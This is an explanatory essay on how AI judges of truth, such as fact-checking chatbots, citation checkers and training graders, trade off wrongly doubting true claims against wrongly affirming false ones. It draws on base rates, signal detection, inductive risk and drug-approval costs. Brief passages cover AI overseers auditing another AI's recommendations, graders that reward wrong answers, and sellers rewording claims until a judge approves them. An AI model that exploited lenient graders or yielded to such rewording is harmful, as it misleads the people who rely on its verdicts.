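# Wrongly Doubting and Wrongly Affirming: How an AI Judge of Truth Should Weigh Its Two Errors

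## The two errors and how they are counted

An AI judge of truth takes a claim and returns a verdict on whether it is true. Fact-checking chatbots do this for news and rumours, citation checkers for the references in scientific papers, and automatic graders for the answers that other AI models produce. People did this work first, and many of the tools for measuring AI judges come from research on human judges.

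A claim is true or false, and the judge affirms it or denies it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: "true" | Verdict: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct endorsement | False debunking |
| **Claim is false** | False endorsement | Correct debunking |

A false debunking is a true claim that the judge calls false. A false endorsement is a false claim that the judge calls true. The two errors rarely do equal harm, so they are counted separately. A judge may also withhold its verdict, with an answer such as "unsure", which falls outside the four combinations of a true or false claim with a verdict of true or false.

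The table only works once somebody has settled what counts as true, which can be harder than it looks. For example, a reference that names a real paper but the wrong conference could be counted as a false citation or as a true one with a mistake in it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that look for invented references, and which program ranked first depended on how such references were counted.

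### Why "false positive" is a trap

In statistics, a "positive" is whatever the test is meant to detect. A citation checker is meant to detect fakes, so Kim and colleagues use "false positive" for a genuine reference that the checker wrongly flags, which is a false debunking. Similarly, a false positive in medical screening is a healthy person whose test indicates disease. A grader of AI models, however, is meant to identify correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic graders that reward models during training, and there a false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, which is a false endorsement. A buyer therefore can't interpret a vendor's advertised false positive rate of 2% without knowing what counts as a positive.

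The meaning of "false alarm", the psychologists' term, reverses in the same way, sometimes between papers on nearly the same task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI overseers audit another AI's recommendations and counted a false alarm whenever an overseer rejected a correct one. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models judge candidate answers, and a false alarm is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Research on misinformation tends to treat truth as the thing to detect. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses "false alarm" for false information that a person judges true, and *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* uses "false positive" for the same mistake.

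The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) has clearer names, "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate", which correspond directly to false endorsement and false debunking.

### One judge, two streams of claims

Suppose a judge catches 90% of false claims and wrongly doubts 10% of true ones. If it receives 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, it returns a "false" verdict on 90 of the 100 false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its "false" verdicts are mistakes. If the same judge receives 500 true claims and 500 false ones, only one in ten of its "false" verdicts is a mistake.

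| | 900 true, 100 false | 500 true, 500 false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debunkings | 90 | 450 |
| False debunkings | 90 | 50 |
| Correct endorsements | 810 | 450 |
| False endorsements | 10 | 50 |
| "False" verdicts that are right | 50% | 90% |
| "True" verdicts that are right | 99% | 90% |
| All verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, and only the base rate differs, meaning the share of claims reaching the judge that are false. Flag precision, the share of claims marked false that really are false, drops from 90% to 50% when falsehoods become rarer. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, so the drop can't be seen from accuracy alone.

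The odds form of Bayes' rule gives flag precision for any stream. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a claim is false before anyone looks at it, multiplied by the catch rate divided by the rate of false debunking. For this judge the multiplier is 90% over 10%, or 9. In the mostly true stream the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the odds that a flag is right are 1 to 1. In the even stream the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 9 to 1.

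Flag precision falls at lower base rates. Kim and colleagues took 2% as a realistic share of invented references in conference submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent checkers they tested, caught 48% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references. Its multiplier is therefore about 9.5, close to that of the imaginary judge. At a 2% base rate, its flag precision is about 16%, so roughly five of every six flags would fall on genuine references. Assuming a different base rate would change every checker's flag precision but not their ranking, because the starting odds are the same for all of them.

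The calculation assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same when the stream changes, but they may not, because a new stream can have harder claims as well as a different base rate. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test set, which come mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. For example, of the claims that a calibrated judge rates 80% likely to be true, about 80% are true. Suppose the judge in the example attaches "90% sure" to every verdict because it scored 90% on a balanced test. That figure is exactly right in the even stream. In the mostly true stream, it is a little too low for the "true" verdicts, which are right 99% of the time, and far too high for the "false" verdicts, which are right 50% of the time. Because 900 of the 1,000 verdicts are still right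 overall, a calibration score that pools them all would not reveal this miscalibration, so someone has to check the "false" verdicts separately.

A well-calibrated judge may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. A judge that rated every claim in the mostly true stream 90% likely to be true would be perfectly calibrated, even though it gave true and false claims the same rating. A low rate of false debunking does not guarantee good calibration either. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged three times as many genuine references as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 30 for Gemini.

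Poor calibration matters most when it makes mistakes hard to spot. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the overseer Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B averaged 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for right acceptances, so a human supervisor could at least sort its judgments by confidence to look for mistakes.

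### Telling true from false, or just doubting more

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study observers looking for faint signals, splits a judge's performance into discernment and lean. The theory treats the evidence that a claim is true as a single number. True claims have higher numbers than false claims on average, but the two distributions overlap. The judge affirms every claim whose number is above a cutoff. Discernment is how far apart the two distributions are, and lean is where the judge puts the cutoff.

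Both can be computed from two observed rates. Let H be the share of true claims that the judge affirms, and F the share of false claims that it affirms. The standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (90% becomes 1.28, and 10% becomes −1.28). The first quantity, d′, measures discernment. The second, c, measures lean, and a positive value means a lean towards doubt. The sign is one more thing to check in each paper: Chen and colleagues score rejection as the "yes" answer, so in their results a more negative c means a more suspicious judge.

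The judge in the example has H = 0.9 and F = 0.1, so its d′ is 2.56 and its c is zero. Its developers, worried about misinformation, might tell it to be more sceptical. If the instruction moves only the cutoff, and the judge now catches 98% of false claims, it must wrongly doubt about 30% of true ones, because its d′ is still 2.56. In the mostly true stream, it catches 98 falsehoods, up from 90, but wrongly doubts about 275 truths, also up from 90. Flag precision falls from 50% to 26%, though anyone who looked only at the catch rate would see an improvement.

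The catch rate is meaningless when a judge calls every claim false. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether AI models can verify claims about where a picture was taken, rejects raw accuracy as a measure because a model that answers "no" to everything gets every false claim right. The smaller open-weight models that Kim and colleagues tried as citation checkers came close to this, flagging more than 95% of all entries, fake and genuine alike.

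Models with similar overall accuracy can also lean toward opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a benchmark that asks whether a model should call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Calling a tool is a different decision from affirming a claim, but the errors are counted the same way, and in both cases models with similar accuracy can need opposite corrections.

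Chen and colleagues found a shift in lean with little change in d′. Five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the evidence of the fault was always shown. The experimenters varied how detailed an account each recommendation gave of the steps the recommending AI claimed to have taken, and whether labels showed which restaurant each piece of evidence described. With no labels and no account, the overseers caught 99% of the faulty recommendations and wrongly rejected 39% of the correct ones. With the most detailed accounts and no labels, they caught all the faulty ones and wrongly rejected 60% of the correct ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. That small rise deserves little weight, because when the catch rate is so close to 100%, d′ depends on a handful of misses. The increase in wrong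 rejections is solid, although it came mainly from three of the five models, and two Claude Opus models barely changed.

Human readers show both quantities too. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of news. People rated true news well above false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, a lean towards doubt of 0.32. These figures come from average ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, criticise this kind of measure because a shift in lean can distort it. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings for some of the studies, and in those, signal detection measures supported both findings.

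Higham and colleagues' more basic complaint about training against misinformation is that a test containing only falsehoods cannot show whether trainees have also begun to doubt the truth. Earlier reanalyses of some popular training games found that players called more items false, whether or not they were, and were no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, covered 33 experiments and 37,025 people and found better discernment with no greater tendency to doubt. The larger sample favours the games, but none of these reanalyses could have separated discernment from general doubt without true items in the tests.

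### Probability, verdict and action

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness in a weather forecast: whether it matches what the forecaster thinks, whether it matches the weather, and whether it benefits the people who use it. A judge of truth needs a similar separation between its private probability that a claim is true, the verdict it states, and what somebody does based on that verdict.

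A language model's "private probability" is shorthand for something researchers must reconstruct from its internal activity or from the pattern across many answers. It can differ greatly from the model's verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Yet a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could rank a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Most of that information reached the final step, where the model weighs "yes" against "no", but the cutoff there was so lenient that the answer was always "yes". Moving that cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

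No cutoff can correct the verdicts of a model that ranks cases in reverse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The models' internal activity separated the two kinds well, but their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock also tested whether models could judge the truth of negated statements. Several models that had completed only their initial training failed to use information they contained, and later training stages fixed this.

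Stronger models seem to make decisions that more closely match the probabilities they give. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about the same case, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. They then tested whether a single hidden number, which they read as a degree of belief, could predict all the answers, and found that it largely could for the most capable models. Weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet.

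A model with a sensible probability may still make a poor decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and let them decline without penalty. The models almost never declined. When the researchers applied the sensible rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence, the scores improved a good deal. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, which is newer, followed stated penalties fairly closely, but it was choosing between two actions and could not decline. Stated confidence is also an imperfect guide to a model's private probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links it more closely to whether a model commits to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

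Often a person or an institution decides how to act on the judge's verdict, and may set its own standard for doing so. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without review. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a checker's flag as a reason for a human to look, because each flag amounts to an accusation against a named author and, at realistic base rates, most flags are wrong.

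## Working out what each error costs

The more harm a mistaken verdict would do, the more evidence a judge should have before giving it. Someone therefore has to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake. One old view holds that this estimate is unnecessary because believing a falsehood is always worse than missing a truth.

### Is one error worse in itself?

The British mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford defended a view of this kind in the 1870s. His essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths. Clifford says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived, because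 his evidence gave him no right to his belief. In a second story, agitators publish grave charges against innocent people without looking for the evidence that would have cleared them. Clifford concludes that nobody should ever believe anything "upon insufficient evidence".

He applied this rule even to beliefs that seem harmless. He argued that each careless belief weakens the habit of testing claims, and that people who don't care whether their beliefs are true encourage others to lie to them.

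The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but also miss every truth. Anyone who puts avoiding error first has chosen to fear error more than the loss of truth, and James thought Clifford's choice expressed a horror of being duped. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded.

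James was defending religious faith, and he allowed belief to go beyond the evidence only when a choice is important, unavoidable and impossible to settle by evidence. He agreed that it is better to wait when waiting does little harm, as in most scientific questions. His argument therefore doesn't justify an AI judge in affirming claims it can't support. He also defended a person's right to believe at their own risk, whereas an AI's mistakes harm the people who rely on it, as the shipowner's harmed his passengers. His argument matters here for the narrower point that doubting has a downside too.

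The shipowner's mistake also shows why neither error can be worse in itself. He endorsed the false claim that his ship was sound, which is the same as dismissing the true claim that it was unsound. Rewording a claim as its opposite turns a false endorsement into a false debunking without changing the harm. Clifford's rule is therefore no reason to prefer the verdict "false". A judge with weak evidence breaks the rule whether it calls a claim true or false, so the only answer the rule allows is "unsure".

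### How much evidence is enough?

Clifford's rule leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that nobody can decide this without judging how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Evidence that is good enough for accepting the buckles may not be good enough for accepting the drug. Scientists who use a conventional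 standard, such as the 5% significance level, still make this judgment, but they make it the same way in every case, whatever is at stake.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same kind of judgment at earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got a different tumour count each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth cancerous can make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needlessly strict regulation, while calling them all harmless can lead to regulation that is too lax. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have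 solved the problem, because other visible liver damage would have identified the rats given higher doses.

An AI judge makes similar choices before it reaches a verdict. It may have to decide whether a blog post counts as evidence, or whether a failed search shows that a scientific paper doesn't exist. If it always resolves these doubts in the same direction, it has in effect moved its cutoff, even if its developers didn't intend this.

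Douglas does not treat the harm a mistake would do as evidence about the claim. A rumour's potential to cause a panic doesn't make it less likely to be true. An AI judge should let the harm affect how high a probability it requires for a verdict, but not the probability itself. Otherwise it may count the harm twice, by lowering the probability and also raising the cutoff, and the probability will mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose.

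### Could the judge just report a probability?

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted Rudner's reasoning but argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious a mistake would be, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example was the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. If the claim is 97% likely to be true, and the doctor needs 99.9% but the vet only 95%, neither accepting nor rejecting it suits both of them. Always using the strictest standard would mean rejecting a claim that is certain enough for the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should either give both of them the probability or make a separate decision for each.

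Rudner had anticipated the first option. He said that reporting a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

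Douglas objects that experts have authority, so people act on what a scientist affirms, and the scientist shares responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion, with a more general account of the form in which scientists must communicate their results. If an AI judge uses the labels "true", "unproven" and "false", for example, someone has to decide which label a 70% probability gets, and the choice depends on what readers will do when they see the label.

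Jeffrey's advice works well for an AI judge when its probabilities are accurate and the user knows what to do with them. It doesn't work for a user who asks for a plain yes or no, or for an automatic grader that must either reward an answer or not. Even when the judge can give a probability, many models' stated confidence is too unreliable for a doctor to base a decision on.

His second option suits a chatbot better than it suited a scientist in 1956, because a chatbot can ask whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey and apply the right standard to each. A label on a public post can't do this, because everybody sees the same label. The label's developers have to choose the standard that does the least harm across all readers, even though it will be wrong for some of them. Jeffrey's example shows that this compromise does some harm, but so does leaving the post unlabelled.

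In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answer Brian MacGillivray, who wants to keep risk assessment free of value judgments. They grant that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but hold that formal methods can't resolve every trade-off in an inquiry. Formal methods can still make explicit the trade-offs they can resolve.

### A procedure for pricing an error

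A rough formula for the cost of an error is

cost = N × a × h × (1 − d × r) + w

Here N is the number of people who receive the verdict, and a is the share of them who act differently because of it. h is the average harm per person who acts, including harm to others. d is the chance that somebody discovers the mistake in time, and r is the share of the harm that a correction would undo. w is any wrong done to the person who made the claim or to the people it is about.

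Suppose 1,000 owners of a space heater ask an AI judge whether the heater can catch fire, and 400 of them will act on the answer. The numbers below are invented and leave out w.

| | Warning is true, judge says "false" | Warning is false, judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| What the 400 owners do | Keep using a dangerous heater | Replace a safe heater |
| Harm per owner | $400 (a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $400,000 fire) | $60 |
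| Harm if nobody corrects the mistake | $160,000 | $24,000 |
| Share of harm that corrections prevent, on average | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of the error | $120,000 | $12,000 |

The false debunking costs ten times as much as the false endorsement, which fits the intuition that it is better to be safe than sorry. But if the chance of a fire were 1 in 10,000, both errors would cost $12,000. Following the intuition would lead to the same choice in both cases, so somebody has to look up how often such heaters catch fire.

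**What people will do.** The harm from an error depends on what people do differently because of the verdict. If an owner had already thrown the heater away, a mistaken "false" does that owner no harm. Measuring how much verdicts change what readers believe and do takes experiments, and the share of readers who act may differ between "true" and "false" verdicts.

The cost of an error depends partly on whether it can be undone. James called a choice trivial if the person can reverse it later. An owner can buy another heater but can't undo a fire. Delay can also make a reversible mistake permanent, for example when a correction arrives after an election.

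Some errors are less likely to be noticed than others. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that this distorts drug approval. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, newspapers can name some of the victims, but when it rejects a good one, nobody can identify the people who die without it. An AI developer who relies on complaints has the same problem, because people who act on a false claim may find out that it was false, while people who ignore a true one may never learn what they missed. Developers should therefore check a sample of verdicts themselves, including those that nobody has complained about.

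An estimate of the harm from an error should include everyone affected. Clifford's shipowner collected the insurance while his passengers drowned. When a conference's citation checker wrongly flags a genuine reference, the author suffers most of the harm. A company that runs an AI judge will notice its own legal and reputational risks more readily than harm to strangers. The estimate should also record who is affected, because a low total can hide a heavy loss for a few people.

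**How many people get the same answer.** If the same people would act on either verdict, doubling their number doubles the harm from both errors and leaves the ratio between them unchanged, though it does justify more effort to get the verdict right. But when one model gives everybody the same wrong answer, the mistake can be harder to notice, since a user who checks with a friend may hear the same thing. Some harms also grow faster than the number of people. If half a town ignores a flood warning, neighbours can still help them, but that is much harder if the whole town ignores it.

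James pointed out that a belief can help make itself true. If an AI wrongly tells millions of depositors that their bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Anyone who later checked the verdict against the outcome would record it as correct.

When the probabilities are unknown, a developer might weigh each error by its worst imaginable outcome. Jeffrey discussed a formal version of this, the minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. He objected that it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear and arranges the facts accordingly. The objection is sound for a question about heaters, but weaker for propaganda or fraud, where a real opponent can look for claims that the judge gets wrong. Even then, both errors have a worst case, and considering only one of them determines the answer in advance.

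### The wrong done to a disbelieved speaker

Some of the harm from a false debunking falls on the person who told the truth. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony an all-white jury rejects. The verdict sends him to prison, but Fricker argues that the jurors also wrong him by failing to treat him as someone who can know things and tell them to others, an ability she regards as an essential part of being a person.

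This wrong belongs in w because it doesn't depend on what anyone does next. If a tenant truthfully reports that her landlord threatened her, and an AI judge calls the report false, the judge wrongs her even if no reader acts on the verdict. Practical harm may follow, because people who expect to be disbelieved stop speaking up.

Fricker counts a mistaken doubt as an injustice only when prejudice causes it, so a hearer who is honestly misled by the evidence has not committed one. Whether a language model can be prejudiced in her sense is debatable, but other people's prejudices in its training data can affect its verdicts. A model that doubted the same report more when the writer used a regional dialect would be a clear candidate for this injustice. A harder case is a witness from a village with no local newspaper, whose true account has no support online. Doubting it may involve no prejudice,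 but the witness still loses credibility. Answering "I can't confirm this" harms the witness less than answering "false" and is also more accurate.

False endorsement can wrong particular people as well. Clifford's agitators ruined the reputations of innocent citizens, and a judge that affirmed their charges would have helped them do it. For an accusation, w therefore applies to both errors, since the accuser has a claim to be believed if the charge is true and the accused has a claim to be cleared if it is false.

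### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts faced this problem long before there were AI judges. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the claim is "the defendant is guilty", a wrongful conviction is a false endorsement and a wrongful acquittal is a false debunking. By Blackstone's ratio, the first is ten times as bad as the second, so a conviction would require a probability of guilt of about 91%. Matthew Hale had earlier put the number of guilty people at five, and Benjamin Franklin later put it at a hundred. None of the three derived his number from an estimate of the harms.

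The ratio is useful as a statement of how bad each mistake is, but people also misread it as a target for the number of mistakes. Suppose a court tries 950 guilty people and 50 innocent ones, acquits 100 of the guilty, and convicts 10 of the innocent. It meets the target of ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, yet it sends one innocent defendant in five to prison. Counts of mistakes depend on the base rate, so a developer who told an AI judge to make ten errors of one kind for each error of the other could get a similarly bad result.

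Criminal trials are a limited model for an AI judge, because an acquittal means that the prosecution has not proved its case, not that the defendant is innocent. That is closer to withholding a verdict than to a verdict of "false". Courts can acquit so readily partly because an acquittal doesn't imply that the accuser lied. An AI that answered every unproven accusation with "false" would be applying the courts' standard to a much stronger statement.

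The other feature is the punishment. Blackstone's ratio is lopsided mostly because the state imprisons the people it convicts, or in his day hanged them. In civil cases, where one party's loss from a mistake is roughly the other's gain, English and American courts usually ask only which side is more likely to be right. The right standard therefore depends on what happens after the verdict, and a developer who applies the criminal standard to claims about celebrities' birthdays lacks the main reason for it.

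### Drug approval with explicit costs

Drug approval is a precedent for weighing the two errors numerically. Approving an ineffective drug falsely endorses the claim that it works, which statisticians call a Type I error. Rejecting an effective drug is a false debunking, or Type II error. Trials conventionally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do the least total harm for each of 25 major diseases.

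An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the calculation in detail. It looks for the trial with the lowest expected cost, where

expected cost = p₀ × α × C₁ + p₁ × β × C₂ + harm during the trial

The paper sets p₀ and p₁, the probabilities that the drug is ineffective and effective, at 50% each. The chance of approving an ineffective drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. C₁ and C₂ are the health losses from those two mistakes. Harm during the trial includes giving patients a useless drug and making everyone else wait for a good one.

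To estimate C₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo scored each disease's severity between 0 and 1. They added its deaths to the years that patients live with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For C₁, they applied the same method to the side effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07. They then multiplied both costs by the number of patients. In the table, the cost ratio is the disease's severity divided by 0.07.

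| Disease | Severity | Cost of rejecting a good drug ÷ cost of approving a bad one | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | about 10 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 7 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | about 6 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | about 4 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
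| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.2% |

The conventional false-positive rate of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The 2019 version leads to the same conclusion, with ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A follow-up study applied the method to ten cancer trials. Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Clinical trial study design* (2017), that terminally ill patients with no existing therapy might reasonably accept a higher risk of a false positive.

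Once there are more than about 200,000 patients, adding more has little effect on the best value of α, but for a disease of given severity it justifies a larger trial, because more people depend on the answer. Larger trials reduce both errors at once, and the best trials would detect more than 98% of effective drugs for nearly every disease. Similarly, for AI judges, the cost ratio determines how to trade one error for the other, and the total cost determines how much effort to put into reducing both.

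Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from a conventional trial to the harms that would justify it. A trial with a 2.5% limit that detects 90% of effective drugs would be best if rejecting a good drug did only about a third as much harm as approving a bad one. Anyone can do the same with an AI judge's cutoff. If the implied ratio of harms looks absurd, the cutoff is probably wrong, even if nobody knows the correct ratio.

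The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The paper assumes that side effects do the same harm for every drug and that ineffective drugs are also harmful. Its severity score for prostate cancer averages mild and fatal cases together. The assumption that a drug has a 50% chance of working matters most. If only one candidate in five worked, the same formula would lower the best limit for pancreatic cancer from 28% to about 7%, because there would be many more bad drugs to approve by mistake. A bad estimate of the base rate can therefore make the limit wrong even if the harms are estimated well.

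Regulators still use fixed limits on error rates. The FDA has drafted nonbinding guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the first approach to trial design that the FDA proposes is calibration to the Type I error rate.

### A dismissed warning and an endorsed cure

The best case for treating false debunking as the worse error is a true safety warning. Suppose a parent asks whether a batch of infant formula is contaminated, as someone online has reported. It is, but the AI judge says the report is false. Switching brands would have cost a few dollars, while the contaminated formula may make the baby permanently ill. An unsure parent might have called the manufacturer or put the tin aside, but the verdict removes the reason to do either. People may discover the mistake only when more babies fall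 ill. The person who reported the contamination also looks like a liar and may keep quiet next time.

This case depends on false warnings doing little harm, which isn't always true. If formula is scarce, throwing away a safe tin can also harm a baby, and people who hear too many false warnings may start to ignore true ones.

The strongest argument for treating false endorsement as the worse error comes from false cures. A patient with an early, treatable cancer asks whether a herbal extract will cure it, and the judge says yes. The patient postpones surgery and the cancer spreads. If the extract did work and the judge wrongly said it didn't, the patient would still have the surgery, and researchers could establish the truth later. A false endorsement also helps sellers, who can reword a claim until the judge approves it and then show the answer to every customer. Clifford's warning that credulous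 people attract liars applies strongly to a judge that anyone can question thousands of times.

But the same false cure does much less harm to a patient whose cancer no existing treatment can help. That patient may lose money and some comfort, while wrongly denying a cure that worked could take away their only chance of survival. This is why the best limit for pancreatic cancer is so high. The ratio of harms between the two errors for "this extract cures cancer" therefore depends on who is asking, and a judge that doesn't know should find out or state which patients its answer is for.

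In both cases, the more harmful mistake is false reassurance, which leads the parent to keep using bad formula and the patient to give up good treatment. But a judge should not simply believe warnings and doubt cures. If the warning "This vaccine is dangerous" is false, endorsing it leads people to give up their protection, just as the false cure did.

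## What wrong verdicts do to readers

To estimate the harm from each error, a developer needs to know how much an AI judge's wrong verdicts sway readers, and whether readers are as easily led to doubt a true claim as to believe a false one. Researchers have measured both by showing people true and false news with and without an AI's verdicts.

### ChatGPT and forty headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people in the United States the same 40 political headlines. The headlines were evenly split between true and false, and between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it on social media.

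Both groups had four conditions. Control participants saw only the headlines. A second set also saw ChatGPT's answer below each headline, a third could click a button to reveal the answer, and a fourth saw a fact check written by a person. The researchers had told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen a claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then classified each answer as "true", "unsure" or "false".

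| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 (15%) | 0 |
| "Unsure" | 13 (65%) | 2 (10%) |
| "False" | 4 (20%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT was good at catching false headlines but affirmed only three of the 20 true ones, so counting only the falsehoods it caught would make it look like a better fact-checker than it was. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, and the researchers suspect that the model's training data contained less about them. The model also couldn't search the web.

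The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's answers did not improve it. Among people who had to see the answers, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. Among people who could choose whether to see the answers, discernment hardly changed.

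The average combines effects that varied with ChatGPT's answer. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Belief in the 18 false headlines it correctly debunked did not fall significantly.

A fall of 12.75 points on a fifth of the true headlines lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. A rise of 9.12 points on a tenth of the false headlines raises average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together these account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point loss, so most of it came from six answers out of 40. But six headlines is a small number to generalise from, and the estimate for the two false ones is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 16.4 points. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of a false endorsement, because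 ChatGPT never called a false headline true.

People who clicked the button to see ChatGPT's answer were much more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't, by 29 points even where ChatGPT had correctly answered "false". The gap is probably due more to who clicked than to the answers themselves, because participants chose which answers to see, and some may have been looking for support for something they already believed.

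### Newer chatbots

ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and newer chatbots that can search the web give far more definite answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. They labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the study.

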